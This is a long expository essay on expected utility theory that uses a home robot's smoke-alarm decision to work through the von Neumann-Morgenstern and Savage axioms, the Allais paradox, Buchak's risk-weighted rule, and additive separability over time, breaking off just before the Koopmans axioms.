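# Likelihood and importance in expected utility: why agents add utilities over histories, and where that fails

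## Probability, utility and the two ways of adding

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how an agent, whether a person or a machine, should choose when it does not know what will happen. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists all use it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) treats it as the orthodox view. For each option, the agent considers each course that events might take and gives it a probability, which measures how likely it is, and a utility, which measures how good it would be. The agent multiplies the two numbers for each course, adds up the products, and takes the option with the largest total.

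Two assumptions in this procedure need a defence. The first is that the worth of an uncertain option is a sum with one term for each possible outcome, which is not obvious. The second is that likelihood and importance are separate quantities.

### The robot's choice

Suppose a home robot detects a faint trace of smoke while the household sleeps. It gives fire a probability of 2%, and it can either wake everyone or stay silent. These options are its *acts*. Fire and no fire are the *states of the world*, possibilities it is unsure of and does not choose. An act and a state together determine a *history*, a complete course of events from the first moment that matters to the last, so there are four histories here. Each has a *utility*, a number for how good it is by the agent's own preferences, which for a robot are whatever its designers gave it.

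| | Fire (2%) | No fire (98%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wake the household | announced fire: −100 | false alarm: −5 | −6.9 |
| Stay silent | unannounced fire: −1000 | quiet night: 0 | −20 |

The last column holds the *expected utility* of each act:

EU(act) = Σ P(state) × u(the history that the act leads to in that state)

The expected utility of each action is a sum over the states. For waking the household, it is 0.02 × (−100) + 0.98 × (−5), or −6.9. For staying silent, it is 0.02 × (−1000) + 0.98 × 0, or −20. So the robot should wake the household, even though it is 98% sure that nothing is wrong.

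In *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972, first published in 1954) explained acts and states with the example of a cook who has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. This description may seem unrealistically simple, and Savage answered two objections to it. The first is that the cook may not know whether one rotten egg would spoil the omelet. Savage makes that fact part of the state, which gives four states instead of two. A robot unsure whether the stairs are passable would likewise split the fire state in two. The second objection is that one decision leads to another. Savage counts a whole plan, such as "wake them, and call the fire brigade if nobody stirs", as a single act, so the agent decides once for every contingency. He admitted that nobody could plan even a picnic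 this way in full detail. In practice people apply the theory to small worlds, and he knew of no general rule for drawing their boundaries.

Let p be the probability of a fire. Waking people has an expected utility of −100p − 5(1 − p), and letting them sleep has an expected utility of −1000p. Waking them is better when 900p > 5(1 − p), so the robot should wake people whenever p exceeds 5/905, about 0.55%.

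In that inequality, 900 is how much better the outcome is if the agent wakes people instead of staying silent when there is a fire, and 5 is how much worse it is when there is none. The *importance* of a state is this difference, the amount of utility that depends on the agent's choice if that state is the actual one. Importance is different from how bad the state is. A meteorite that would flatten the house whether or not anyone was awake would be far worse than a fire, but its importance for this choice would be zero, because it would add the same term to both totals and the two terms would cancel.

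The choice depends on probability times stakes, which gives 0.02 × 900 = 18 in favour of waking the household and 0.98 × 5 = 4.9 in favour of silence. The margin, 13.1, equals the difference between the two expected utilities, −6.9 and −20. Another robot might give fire only a tenth of the probability, 0.2%, but have ten times as much at stake, 9000. It would weigh 18 against 4.99 and also wake the household, by nearly the same margin. Someone who saw only that the robot woke the household could not tell which of the two robots it was.

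### What entitles an agent to multiply and add

No possible night has a utility of −6.9, so it is fair to ask why the robot should base its choice on that number.

An old answer is based on the long run. By the laws of large numbers, if the robot faces enough independent nights like this one, its average utility per night will very probably be close to the expected utility, so a policy of silence will almost surely turn out worse. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, explains why few philosophers accept this. A series of choices can be good overall and still contain bad ones, so the argument doesn't show that each choice is good. Any real series is also finite, so there is some chance that silence would have turned out better. To judge that a high probability of a good total outweighs a small probability of a terrible one, the agent already needs the rule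 for weighing probabilities against utilities that the argument was meant to justify. The argument also depends on a separate assumption about time, that a long run of nights is exactly as good as the sum of its nights.

The usual defence today is a *representation theorem*, a proof that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described by a given formula. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known one in 1944. It takes probabilities as given and concerns preferences between *lotteries*, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. For example, staying silent is a lottery with a 2% chance of an unannounced fire and a 98% chance of a quiet night. The outcomes can be histories of any length. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) applies the theorem to AI agents. There, a history is an alternating sequence of observations and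 actions, and the agent's way of choosing and its environment together determine the probability of each history.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern laid down four conditions:

- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
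- *Independence*: the agent's preference between A and B stays the same if a chance of some third lottery C, equally large in both cases, takes the place of part of each.

An agent's preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a utility function u on outcomes such that the agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility, Σ p × u(outcome). Independence is the main condition that justifies the sum, and it is also the most disputed.

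Some people also doubt continuity. Many feel that they should not accept any chance of death, however small, for ten dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

Continuity also gives a way to measure utility. With the quiet night set at 0 and the unannounced fire at −1000, each other utility in the table describes a lottery between those two outcomes that the household would accept as a fair exchange. The −5 for a false alarm means that the household is indifferent between a certain false alarm and a 1-in-200 chance of an unannounced fire, with a quiet night otherwise. The −100 for an announced fire means that it is indifferent between a certain announced fire and the same lottery with a 1-in-10 chance.

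Ranking the four histories is not enough. If the false alarm had a utility of −50 instead of −5, the ranking would be the same, but waking would score −51 and the robot should stay silent. Sums of money cannot replace utilities either. Poole and Mackworth (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Lecture 9.1*, ask their students to choose between a million dollars and an even chance of two million or nothing. Both options have the same expected sum of money, so anyone who prefers the sure million is not ranking lotteries by expected money.

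The theorem does not fix the zero or the unit of utility. If u represents an agent's preferences, so does a × u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperatures. If we divide the robot's utilities by 10 and add 100, the unannounced fire becomes 0, the announced one 90, the false alarm 99.5 and the quiet night 100. Waking now has an expected utility of 99.31 and silence 98, and the threshold is still 5/905. Importance is a difference between utilities, so it does not depend on the zero, but its size does depend on the unit (900 has become 90, and 5 has become 0.5). Only the ratio between the stakes in the two states, 180 to 1, is meaningful. For the same reason, we cannot use these utilities to compare households. Two families could have identical tables even if one minds everything far more than the other.

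A household robot, unlike a casino, has no official odds to start from. Savage's theorem derives probabilities as well as utilities from an agent's preferences. The agent ranks acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every state, and we can infer its beliefs from how it ranks bets. Suppose the robot's owner can choose between two bets with the same prize. One pays if there is a fire in her house tonight, and the other pays if a ball drawn from an urn of a hundred is red. If she is indifferent between the bets when exactly two of the balls are red, her probability for fire is 2%. This inference holds only if the prize is worth as much to her when her house is on fire as when it isn't, an assumption that critics of Savage's result have attacked.

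If an agent's preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, there is exactly one probability function P over the states, and a utility function u that is unique apart from its zero and unit, such that the agent ranks every act by Σ P(state) × u(outcome of the act in that state). The axioms include a counterpart of independence and a requirement that the agent rank outcomes in the same order whichever state is actual. They also require the states to be divided very finely. Fire and no fire are too few, so the owner needs something like the urn to supply more. The agent must also rank acts that nobody could perform, such as one that ends in a quiet night even if the house is burning.

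The robot starts from a probability of 2% and a utility of −1000 and works out what to prefer, while both theorems start from preferences and construct the probabilities and utilities. Easwaran points out that, on the standard reading, having certain probabilities and utilities just means having preferences that fit them. If a robot had 2% and −1000 in its memory but stayed silent, it would not be acting badly by its own standards, because those numbers would not be its probabilities and utilities. That is an awkward conclusion about a machine whose designers wrote the numbers into it. Easwaran develops an alternative that starts with probability and utility and requires preferences to fit them.

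### Across histories and over time

Every sum so far has been over possible histories, only one of which will happen. We can also sum over the moments within a single history. Suppose the designers score each night separately and take the value of a year to be the total of its nightly scores. This sum does not involve probability. Even when the year is over and every night is on record, we can still ask whether the year was as good as that total.

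An agent's values for the separate days of a week often can't be added to give the value of the whole week. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of someone who likes a glass of wine now and then but not every day. Whether wine on Thursday makes the week better depends on Wednesday, so no fixed value for a Thursday glass will give the right total. In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu proved when such a sum is possible. Roughly, given complete and transitive preferences over lists of three or more items, it is possible exactly when the agent's ranking of lists that differ in some positions never depends on what fills the positions where they agree. This condition closely resembles the independence axiom, but that axiom concerns alternatives of which only one ever happens, whereas Wednesday's wine and Thursday's wine both get drunk, and the first can make the second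 less enjoyable.

An agent can add utilities across possible histories, weighted by probability, without adding them over time within each history. Suppose that over two nights a household assigns utility 0 to no false alarms, −5 to one on either night, and −40 to two, because after the second it unplugs the robot. If the household ranks every lottery over these histories by expected utility, it meets all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. But the first false alarm lowers utility by 5 and the second by 35, and no change of zero or unit makes these drops equal, so the utility of a history is not a sum over nights. Counting −1 for each false alarm ranks the histories correctly, which is enough when nothing is uncertain, but it can misrank gambles. Under that count, one certain false alarm ties at −1 with an even chance of none or two, whereas the household prefers the certain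 false alarm because its expected utilities for the two options are −5 and −20.

Conversely, an agent can add over time without adding across histories. A robot might score each history as the sum of its nights but rank its acts by the worst history each could lead to. When it detects the trace of smoke, this robot compares −1000 with −100 and wakes everyone at any probability of fire above zero, so the 0.55% threshold no longer applies.

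Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards, normally uses both additions, because the agent tries to maximize the expected value of a sum of rewards. The four conditions on lotteries guarantee a utility for each whole history. Bowling and colleagues had to add a fifth axiom to break that utility into rewards that depend only on the current step. This axiom specifies how the strength of a preference between two histories changes when the same extra step is added before both.

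## Adding across possible histories: the independence axiom

In symbols, von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition is that, for any lotteries A, B and C and any probability p above zero:

A is at least as good as B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C is at least as good as pB + (1 − p)C.

Here pA + (1 − p)C is the lottery that leads to A with probability p and to C otherwise.

Savage's counterpart is the *sure-thing principle*. His acts come without probabilities, so he states the condition in terms of what happens in each state. Take any event E and four acts:

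| | If E | If not E |
|---|---|---|
| f | X | Z |
| g | Y | Z |
| f′ | X | W |
| g′ | Y | W |

An agent who prefers f to g must also prefer f′ to g′. In the smoke example, let E be a fire, X an announced fire and Y an unannounced one. If the household prefers X to Y when a night without a fire would be quiet (Z), it must still prefer X to Y when a night without a fire would bring a false alarm (W).

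### From a ranking to a weighted sum

The robot's two options show how the proof works. On a scale where an unannounced fire is 0 and a quiet night is 1, the household's utilities are 0.9 for an announced fire and 0.995 for a false alarm. This means the household finds an announced fire exactly as good as a gamble with a 0.9 chance of a quiet night and a 0.1 chance of an unannounced fire, and a false alarm exactly as good as the same gamble with a 0.995 chance of a quiet night.

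Waking the household is a lottery with a 2% chance of an announced fire and a 98% chance of a false alarm. We first replace the announced fire with the lottery that the household finds exactly as good. The 98% chance of a false alarm stays the same, so by independence the household is indifferent to the replacement. We then replace the false alarm in the same way.

Only two final outcomes are now left, and waking is equivalent to a quiet night with probability 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.995 = 0.9931 and an unannounced fire otherwise. (This assumes the household treats a lottery over lotteries like a single lottery with the same final probabilities.) Staying silent gives a quiet night with probability 0.98. The two options therefore share a 98% chance of a quiet night and a 0.69% chance of an unannounced fire. They differ only in the remaining 1.31%, where waking is equivalent to a quiet night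 and silence to an unannounced fire. By independence again, waking is better.

The same steps work for any lottery with finitely many outcomes. If outcome xᵢ has probability pᵢ, the lottery is just as good as one that gives the best outcome with probability Σ pᵢ × u(xᵢ) and the worst outcome otherwise. The expected utility is the total probability of the best outcome after all the exchanges.

Independence matters most in the replacement step. We assigned a value to a false alarm by considering it alone, and then used that value inside a larger lottery. If the household minded a false alarm more when the alternative was a quiet night than when it was a fire, we could not use a single value for it.

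### Why should preferences have this structure?

The proof assumes independence and does not explain why anyone's preferences should satisfy it. Wei Dai (2009) presented this as a puzzle in *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*. It seemed clear to him that human preferences satisfy independence at least approximately, whereas a transitive ranking picked at random probably would not.

In the discussion that followed, he described a choice among three boxes. Two are transparent and free, one holding an apple and the other an orange. The third is opaque, costs a penny, and holds one fruit or the other depending on a coin he has already flipped. To exclude any later benefit from a varied diet, he supposed the universe ends as soon as you have eaten. If your utility depends only on the fruit and the penny, the opaque box is worth the average of the two fruits minus a penny, so it can't be the best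 choice.

Wei Dai then noticed that this was too quick. You might prefer an apple if the coin lands heads and an orange if it lands tails, and then an opaque box with that arrangement would be best. Independence rules out the narrower pattern of preferring both possible opaque boxes to both transparent ones. If you prefer "apple on heads, orange on tails" to the transparent orange, you want an apple on heads, given an orange on tails. If you also prefer "orange on heads, apple on tails" to the transparent apple, you want an orange on heads, given an apple on tails, so what you want on heads depends on what you would have got on tails.

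Someone with these preferences wants variety across possible histories, even though only one of them will happen. This is different from wanting things that go well together within one history, such as a games console and a game that runs on it. Wei Dai proposed a decision theory that permits preferring the opaque box, because it allows preferences over whole sets of worlds.

The most direct argument for independence is that only one history will happen. The apple on heads and the orange on tails never exist together, so neither can make the other better or worse, whereas drinking wine on Wednesday can change how good it is to drink wine on Thursday. If the two outcomes can't affect each other, an apple on heads has the same value whatever would have happened on tails. An outcome that two options share in some state then contributes equally to both, and we can ignore it when we compare them.

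The premise that only one history is actual does not hold for every kind of uncertainty. Wei Dai observed in *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* that the axiom makes sense when p is a probability about the state of the world, but does not seem to when the uncertainty is indexical (about who or where one is in the world). If someone makes two copies of you and gives one an apple and the other an orange, both outcomes happen, so you could reasonably care about the combination of fruits.

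Even in ordinary cases, the fact that two outcomes can't interact doesn't establish that each makes a fixed contribution to an option's value. An option has features that no single history has, such as how bad its worst case is and how widely its outcomes vary. Defenders of independence think these features should matter only through the individual outcomes, but this is very close to what the axiom itself requires, so it doesn't give a critic who cares about the worst case a separate reason to stop caring about it.

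### The Allais choices and the coin flip

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published what became the best-known counterexample. In a common version of it, you hold one of a hundred lottery tickets. You choose first between a sure million dollars and a gamble, and then, separately, between two long shots:

| | 89 tickets | 10 tickets | 1 ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | $1m | $1m | $1m |
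| Gamble | $1m | $5m | $0 |
| 11% chance of $1m | $0 | $1m | $1m |
| 10% chance of $5m | $0 | $5m | $0 |

Many people take the sure million in the first choice and the 10% chance of five million in the second. They don't want to risk getting nothing when they could have had a million for certain. In the second choice they will probably get nothing anyway, so they think a slightly larger risk is worth taking for a much larger prize.

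These preferences violate independence. In each choice, the 89 tickets pay the same whichever option you take. Without them, both choices are between a million on each of eleven tickets and five million on ten of them with nothing on the last. Independence therefore requires you to play safe both times or take the risk both times.

No assignment of utilities can fix this. If you maximize expected utility and prefer the sure million, then

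0.11 × u($1m) > 0.10 × u($5m) + 0.01 × u($0).

If you prefer the 10% chance of five million, the same inequality is reversed, so the fifth million being worth less than the first can't explain both preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same preferences with prizes of $2,400 and $2,500, so the pattern doesn't depend on enormous sums.

The other well-known case is about fairness. A parent has one treat and two children, Ann and Ben. She is indifferent between giving it to Ann and giving it to Ben, but she would rather flip a coin than do either. By independence, if giving the treat to Ann is as good as giving it to Ben, then replacing Ann with Ben in the coin flip doesn't change how good the flip is. After that replacement, Ben gets the treat however the coin lands, so the original flip can't be better than simply giving it to Ben. Yet most people would think the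 parent is being sensible.

The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* lists three possible responses to the Allais preferences: give up expected utility theory, conclude that the preferences are irrational after all, or redescribe the choice so that they fit the theory.

### Redescribing the outcomes

Redescribing the histories works well for the parent. "Ann gets the treat because she won a fair toss" is a different history from "Ann gets the treat because her mother picked her." If the parent gives the fair histories a higher utility, then flipping the coin maximizes expected utility.

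This also explains why she stops after one flip. If she always preferred an even chance to giving the treat to a particular child, she would want to flip again as soon as the coin came up for Ann, and she would never hand it over. She would probably also be less happy to let a neighbour decide by naming a favourite, even if she thought the neighbour was equally likely to name either child. That suggests she cares about how the decision comes about, which is part of the history, and not just about the 50% chance.

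One defence of the Allais preferences, which the Stanford Encyclopedia traces to the philosopher John Broome, is that the outcome "$0" leaves out regret. If you turn down a sure million and then draw the losing ticket, you get nothing, and you regret your choice much more than you would regret losing a long shot. Once the descriptions of the outcomes include regret, the two choices are no longer identical when we ignore the 89 tickets, so the preferences no longer violate independence.

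How much regret this requires depends on the other utilities. Suppose that nothing, one million and five million have utilities 0, 1 and 2. The gamble then has an expected utility of 1.09 before we account for regret. To bring that below 1, the utility of getting nothing and regretting it must be below −9, so the regret would have to be more than nine times as bad as missing out on a million by itself. But if five million is only slightly better than one million, with a utility of 1.11, a utility below −0.1 is enough.

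Critics say that this defence makes the axiom empty. Whenever someone's preferences violate independence, we can add another detail to the outcomes and say that they care about it. If we can always do this, no set of preferences counts as a violation, and we can't use the theory to show that anyone's preferences are inconsistent.

Some defenders, including Broome, accept limits on which outcomes count as different. On one version, two outcomes count as different only if it is reasonable to care about the difference. The parent's preference easily passes this test. For Allais, however, the original disagreement becomes one about whether it is reasonable to mind getting nothing more if you could have had a million for certain. Other philosophers accept that the theory excludes no preferences and treat it as a framework for describing what a person believes and wants.

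Redescription also creates difficulties for Savage's theorem, which requires the agent to rank every assignment of outcomes to states. She would have to rank acts that lead to "nothing, after turning down a sure million" even where nobody had offered her a sure million. Buchak argues in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* that if we treat every outcome of every act as distinct, and place no outside limits on the utilities, the same choices are compatible with any probability function. We could still represent the agent as adding up utilities weighted by probability, but we couldn't work out from her choices how likely she thinks anything is.

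### Buchak's risk-weighted rule

Buchak takes the Allais preferences at face value and changes the rule instead. Alongside probability and utility, she gives the agent a third attitude, a *risk function* r, which measures how much the agent takes account of worse outcomes as opposed to better ones. It converts probabilities into weights, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, and rises continuously in between. To apply it, we list the outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ. The *risk-weighted expected utility* is then

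REU = u(x₁) + r(P(x₂ or better)) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(P(xₙ)) × [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The agent starts with the utility she is certain of getting, then adds each possible improvement weighted by r(p), where p is her chance of getting at least that much. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an improvement she has a 10% chance of getting receives a weight of only 1%.

With r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, one million and five million, the Allais options come out as follows:

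| | Risk-weighted | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Sure million | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901 | 1.09 |
| 11% chance of $1m | 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 | 0.11 |
| 10% chance of $5m | 0.10² × 2 = 0.02 | 0.20 |

The risk-weighted agent takes the sure million and then the 10% chance of five million, as many people do. An expected-utility maximizer with the same utilities would take the riskier option both times. The difference comes from how much weight the risk-weighted agent gives to an extra 1% chance of nothing. Lowering the chance of at least a million from 100% to 99% reduces its weight by 1 − 0.9801 = 0.0199, while lowering it from 11% to 10% reduces its weight by only 0.0121 − 0.01 = 0.0021.

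Easwaran (2026) explains in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* that we can also write this rule as a weighted sum of utilities. In the gamble, five million has a probability of 10% and a weight of 0.01, one million has a probability of 89% and a weight of 0.9701, and nothing has a probability of 1% and a weight of 0.0199. So the agent still adds across histories, with one term for each, but the weight of a history now depends on where it ranks among the others as well as on its probability.

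Buchak defends this by appeal to means and ends. She thinks an option should get better if any of its possible outcomes does, but sees no reason why it must improve in exact proportion to that outcome's probability. Her axioms are essentially Savage's with a weaker version of the sure-thing principle. The economist John Quiggin published the formula in 1982 as a description of how people choose, whereas Buchak argues that it is rational to choose this way. Easwaran extends the formula to allow infinite weights, so that an agent can give absolute priority to the worst outcome, as the worst-case robot did, and still value improvements to the other outcomes.

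Buchak's rule, however, does not account for the parent's preference for the coin flip. If Ann's getting the treat and Ben's getting it have the same utility, neither outcome improves on the other, so r has no effect and the coin flip has that same utility. Accounting for her preference still requires redescribing the outcomes.

In *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, Pettigrew (2020) argues that we can redescribe Buchak's cases as well, and that orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that hers can. His method gives each outcome a new utility that depends on which act it belongs to. This utility is the outcome's contribution to the act's risk-weighted total, divided by the outcome's probability. In the Allais gamble, winning nothing gets 0, one million gets 0.9701 ÷ 0.89 = 1.09, and five million gets 0.02 ÷ 0.10 = 0.2. The expected value of these new utilities is 0.9901,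 which equals the gamble's risk-weighted total.

But five million now has a lower utility than one million. Buchak's more serious objection is that even this order is arbitrary. If we subtract 2 from all the original utilities, which changes no preferences, the same method gives −3.98 for nothing, −1.09 for one million and 0 for five million, so five million is best again. Pettigrew's numbers reproduce the agent's choices, but it is hard to see how they could also measure how much she values each outcome, since their order depends on an arbitrary choice of zero.

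### Changing plans midway

Another argument for independence is that people who violate it will do badly by their own standards. In the simplest version, which Wei Dai attributes to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, a trader can turn them into *money pumps* by repeatedly charging them for exchanges that leave them where they started. Wei Dai replied that a money pump requires circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Preferences that violate independence can still be transitive. Those given by Buchak's rule are, because the rule assigns each option a single number and ranks options by that number.

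A stronger version of the argument is about choices over time. Its premises are that someone who violates independence will, in some series of choices, end up with something worse than she could have had, and that this is irrational. The philosopher R. A. Briggs used this argument against Buchak, who discusses it using the example of Rhoda, a character with the risk function r(p) = p².

Suppose Rhoda prefers the sure million to the gamble. Before she chooses, someone offers to tell her whether her ticket is one of the 89, and to pay her a small sum for listening. If it is one of the 89, both options pay a million and her choice doesn't matter. If it isn't, the gamble is a 10-in-11 chance of five million. With the utilities above, this is worth 2 × (10/11)², or about 1.65, while the million is still worth 1. So she will now want to gamble.

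Whether she loses anything depends on how she plans:

- If she is *naive*, she accepts the payment and intends to take the million, but changes her mind if her ticket is not one of the 89. Her plan amounts to the gamble plus the payment. If the payment is worth less than 0.0099, she ranked this below the million with no payment at all.
- If she is *sophisticated*, she predicts that she would change her mind, so she refuses the information and the payment. She gets the million, but she could have had the million and the payment.
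- If she is *resolute*, she accepts the payment, listens, and takes the million as planned. She loses nothing.

Buchak agrees with Briggs that naive Rhoda is irrational, but disagrees about sophisticated Rhoda. Briggs argues that sophisticated Rhoda could have had the million plus the payment, because she only had to accept the payment and then choose the million. Buchak answers that this depends on what an agent is. If Rhoda is a series of momentary selves, each of whom can only predict what the later ones will do, then none of them can choose the whole sequence. They are like two people who each do the best they can, given what the other will do, and end up with a result that is worse for both, though neither has been irrational. If Rhoda is instead a single agent who lasts through time, she can choose the whole sequence, so she has no reason to treat her later choice as fixed and should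 be resolute.

I think of the refusal of information as the most uncomfortable part of this reply.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1967 proof by the statistician I. J. Good that an expected-utility maximizer will always seek free evidence that may bear on a decision. Sophisticated Rhoda turns down such evidence even when someone pays her to take it. Resolute Rhoda doesn't turn it down, but after hearing that her ticket is not one of the 89, she takes a million even though she would now prefer to gamble. She must think that the 89 tickets she didn't draw still matter to her choice, contrary to the argument from a single actual history.

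### Other objections to risk-weighting

Briggs also argues that Rhoda can't reliably simplify her decisions as an expected-utility maximizer can, by working out what part of a lottery is worth and then substituting anything of equal or greater value. A 10-in-11 chance of five million is worth 1.65 to her by itself, but if she substitutes it for the million on the last eleven tickets, the value of the whole lottery falls from 1 to 0.9901. Buchak holds that Rhoda can still simplify her problems in natural ways, but concedes that ordinary decisions are harder for Rhoda.

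Pettigrew, in *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014), objects that if an agent violates expected utility theory, her preferences among acts don't line up with her estimates of their value. Buchak illustrates the objection with a fair coin. A bet on heads pays 100 units of utility if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, a bet on tails does the reverse, and not betting gives 50 for certain. An expected-utility maximizer values all three options at 50. Rhoda values each bet at 25 and not betting at 50. If we measure error by the squared difference between an option's estimated value and what it turns out to be worth, the expected-utility maximizer's errors add up to 5,000 however the coin lands, and Rhoda's add up to 6,250.

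Buchak replies that Rhoda is ranking acts as ways of getting what she wants, not estimating how they will turn out. Rhoda cares more about errors when things go badly than when they go well, so counting all errors equally assumes the attitude to risk that she rejects. This reply seems right, but Buchak admits that it means we can no longer think of the value of an option as an accurate guess about its outcome.

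Buchak's rule may also fail to explain the Allais preferences. Thoma and Weisberg (2019), in *No escape from Allais*, argue that the rule applies only in a "grand world", where outcomes include everything the agent cares about, and that it has difficulty accounting for the usual Allais preferences there. Winning a million dollars is not such an outcome, because the winner's life could still go well or badly.

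The Allais pattern can disappear once the rest of Rhoda's life is taken into account. Suppose that, whatever she wins, the rest of her life is equally likely to add 1 unit of utility or subtract 1. With r(p) = p², the sure million is now worth 0.50 and the gamble 0.54, so Rhoda gambles. She also still prefers the 10% chance of five million, worth −0.39, to the 11% chance of one million, worth −0.44. The pattern disappears because the "sure" million no longer guarantees a fixed total utility. This is not a general proof, since other numbers could bring the pattern back. Buchak answered an earlier version of the challenge in *Replies to Commentators* (2017), and Thoma and Weisberg list technical and philosophical problems with both of her replies.

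Bottomley and Williamson, in *Rational risk‐aversion* (2024), agree with Buchak that expected utility theory prohibits reasonable preferences, but think she gives up too much. Her rule violates *Betweenness*, which says that if you are indifferent between two options, you should also be indifferent to randomizing between them. For example, Rhoda is indifferent between 25 units for certain and an even chance of 100 or nothing. If a coin decides which of these she gets, she has a 25% chance of nothing, a 50% chance of 25 and a 25% chance of 100. Under Buchak's rule, this is worth 0.75² × 25 + 0.25² × 75 = 18.75. Rhoda would therefore give up as much as 6.25 units to avoid tossing a coin between two options she considers equally good.

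Bottomley and Williamson also object that both expected utility theory and Buchak's theory require the same attitude to risk whether the stakes are loose change or millions of dollars. They defend *weighted-linear utility theory*, in which each outcome has a weight w as well as a utility, and the value of an option is

Σ p × w(x) × u(x) ÷ Σ p × w(x).

If nothing has a weight of 11, and one million and five million each have a weight of 1, the sure million is worth 1 and the gamble 1.09 ÷ 1.10, or about 0.991. The 11% chance of one million is worth about 0.011 and the 10% chance of five million 0.02, so the agent has the Allais preferences. This rule satisfies Betweenness, because the value of a mixture is a weighted average of the values of its parts. It still violates independence, because every possible outcome affects the total we divide by. It also rules out the parent's preference for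 a coin flip, because preferring to randomize between two equally good options violates Betweenness.

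## Adding over time: when a history's utility is a sum of rewards

In the discussion of *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, one reader offered what looked like a counterexample to independence. If you have a game for the Nintendo, you would rather own a Nintendo than a PlayStation. If your game is for the PlayStation, you would rather own a PlayStation. Suppose a console with a game that runs on it has a utility of 10, and a console with the wrong game has a utility of 0:

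| | Nintendo game | PlayStation game |
|---|---|---|
| Nintendo | 10 | 0 |
| PlayStation | 0 | 10 |

If the utility of each pair were the console's value plus the game's value, the Nintendo would have to be worth more than the PlayStation to fit the first column and less to fit the second. So we can't value each purchase separately and add the values.

Wei Dai replied that this rules out adding utilities of events within one world, but doesn't violate independence. Independence only concerns different possible histories, and you own the console and the game in the same history. Suppose you buy a Nintendo before a friend brings you a game, and you think she is equally likely to bring one that works on it, for a utility of 10, or one that doesn't, for a utility of 0. The purchase has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. You can still add across histories this way, even though you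 can't get the 10 or the 0 by adding utilities for the parts of a history.

### Separability and Debreu's theorem

In *Separability*, Weirich (2015) calls one part of a whole *separable* from the others if the ranking of that part's versions agrees with the ranking of the wholes however we fix the other parts. In a basket of apples and bananas where more fruit is always better, the apples are separable from the bananas. The console is not separable from the game, because no ranking of the two consoles fits both columns of the table.

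A sum requires more than this. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* distinguishes two strengths of separability, using the example of someone choosing a flat by size, location and cost alone. Her preferences are *weakly separable* if, whenever two flats differ in just one of these respects, her preference between them doesn't depend on the other two. They are *strongly separable* if her preference between two flats never depends on what they have in common, however many differences there are. Suppose that at £500 a month she prefers 50 square metres in the centre to 40 square metres by the beach, but at £400 she prefers the beach flat. Her preferences can still be weakly separable, because the flats differ in both size and location, but they aren't strongly separable, because her choice depends on the rent, which is the same for both flats.

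In *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory* (1959), Debreu showed that with three or more attributes, strong separability is the condition for utility to be a sum. It is easy to show that a sum implies strong separability. Suppose the utility of a list is V₁(A₁) + V₂(A₂) + … + Vₙ(Aₙ), where each V gives the value of one attribute. If two lists agree in some positions, their terms for those positions are equal and cancel when we compare the totals, so what fills those positions can't affect the preference. It is harder to show that every strongly separable ranking has such a sum. Debreu did this with a theorem about three families of parallel lines in a plane. He applied the same theorem to choices under uncertainty, which helps explain why his condition looks so much like independence.

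With only two attributes, separability doesn't guarantee that utility can be written as a sum. Suppose you care only about how many cups of coffee you have in the morning and in the afternoon, up to two each time, and you always prefer another cup. Each half of the day is then separable from the other. Suppose also that you are indifferent between one cup in the morning only and one in the afternoon only, and between two in the morning only and two in the afternoon only. If utility is a sum, one cup must add the same value at either time, and so must two, so you must be indifferent between two cups followed by one and one followed by two. If you prefer two followed by one, no sum can represent your preferences.

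We need a further condition, *double cancellation*, to exclude such cases. If ⟨A₁, B₁⟩ is at least as good as ⟨A₂, B₂⟩, and ⟨A₂, B₃⟩ is at least as good as ⟨A₃, B₁⟩, then ⟨A₁, B₃⟩ must be at least as good as ⟨A₃, B₂⟩. The attributes also have to vary finely enough. *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* shows by example that separability alone doesn't guarantee that utility is a sum unless at least three attributes are "solvable", which roughly means that we can adjust them to offset changes in other attributes exactly.

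A sum can rank every list correctly and still misrank gambles, as the count of false alarms can, so an agent that faces uncertainty needs a stronger condition than Debreu's.

When such conditions hold, utility is simpler to specify. If an agent cares about ten independent yes-or-no questions, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and each could have its own utility. If utility is additive, 20 numbers are enough, one for each answer to each question.

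### Stationarity and discounting

When the positions in a list are successive days, strong separability gives us a sum with one term per day, but the same event could still have a completely different value on each day. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, studied preferences over streams of consumption that go on forever, and his postulates connect the days. We can write (c, S) for a stream that begins with c today and continues with S, and ≿ for "is at least as good as". Two of the postulates in *The Koopmans Axiomatization* are then:

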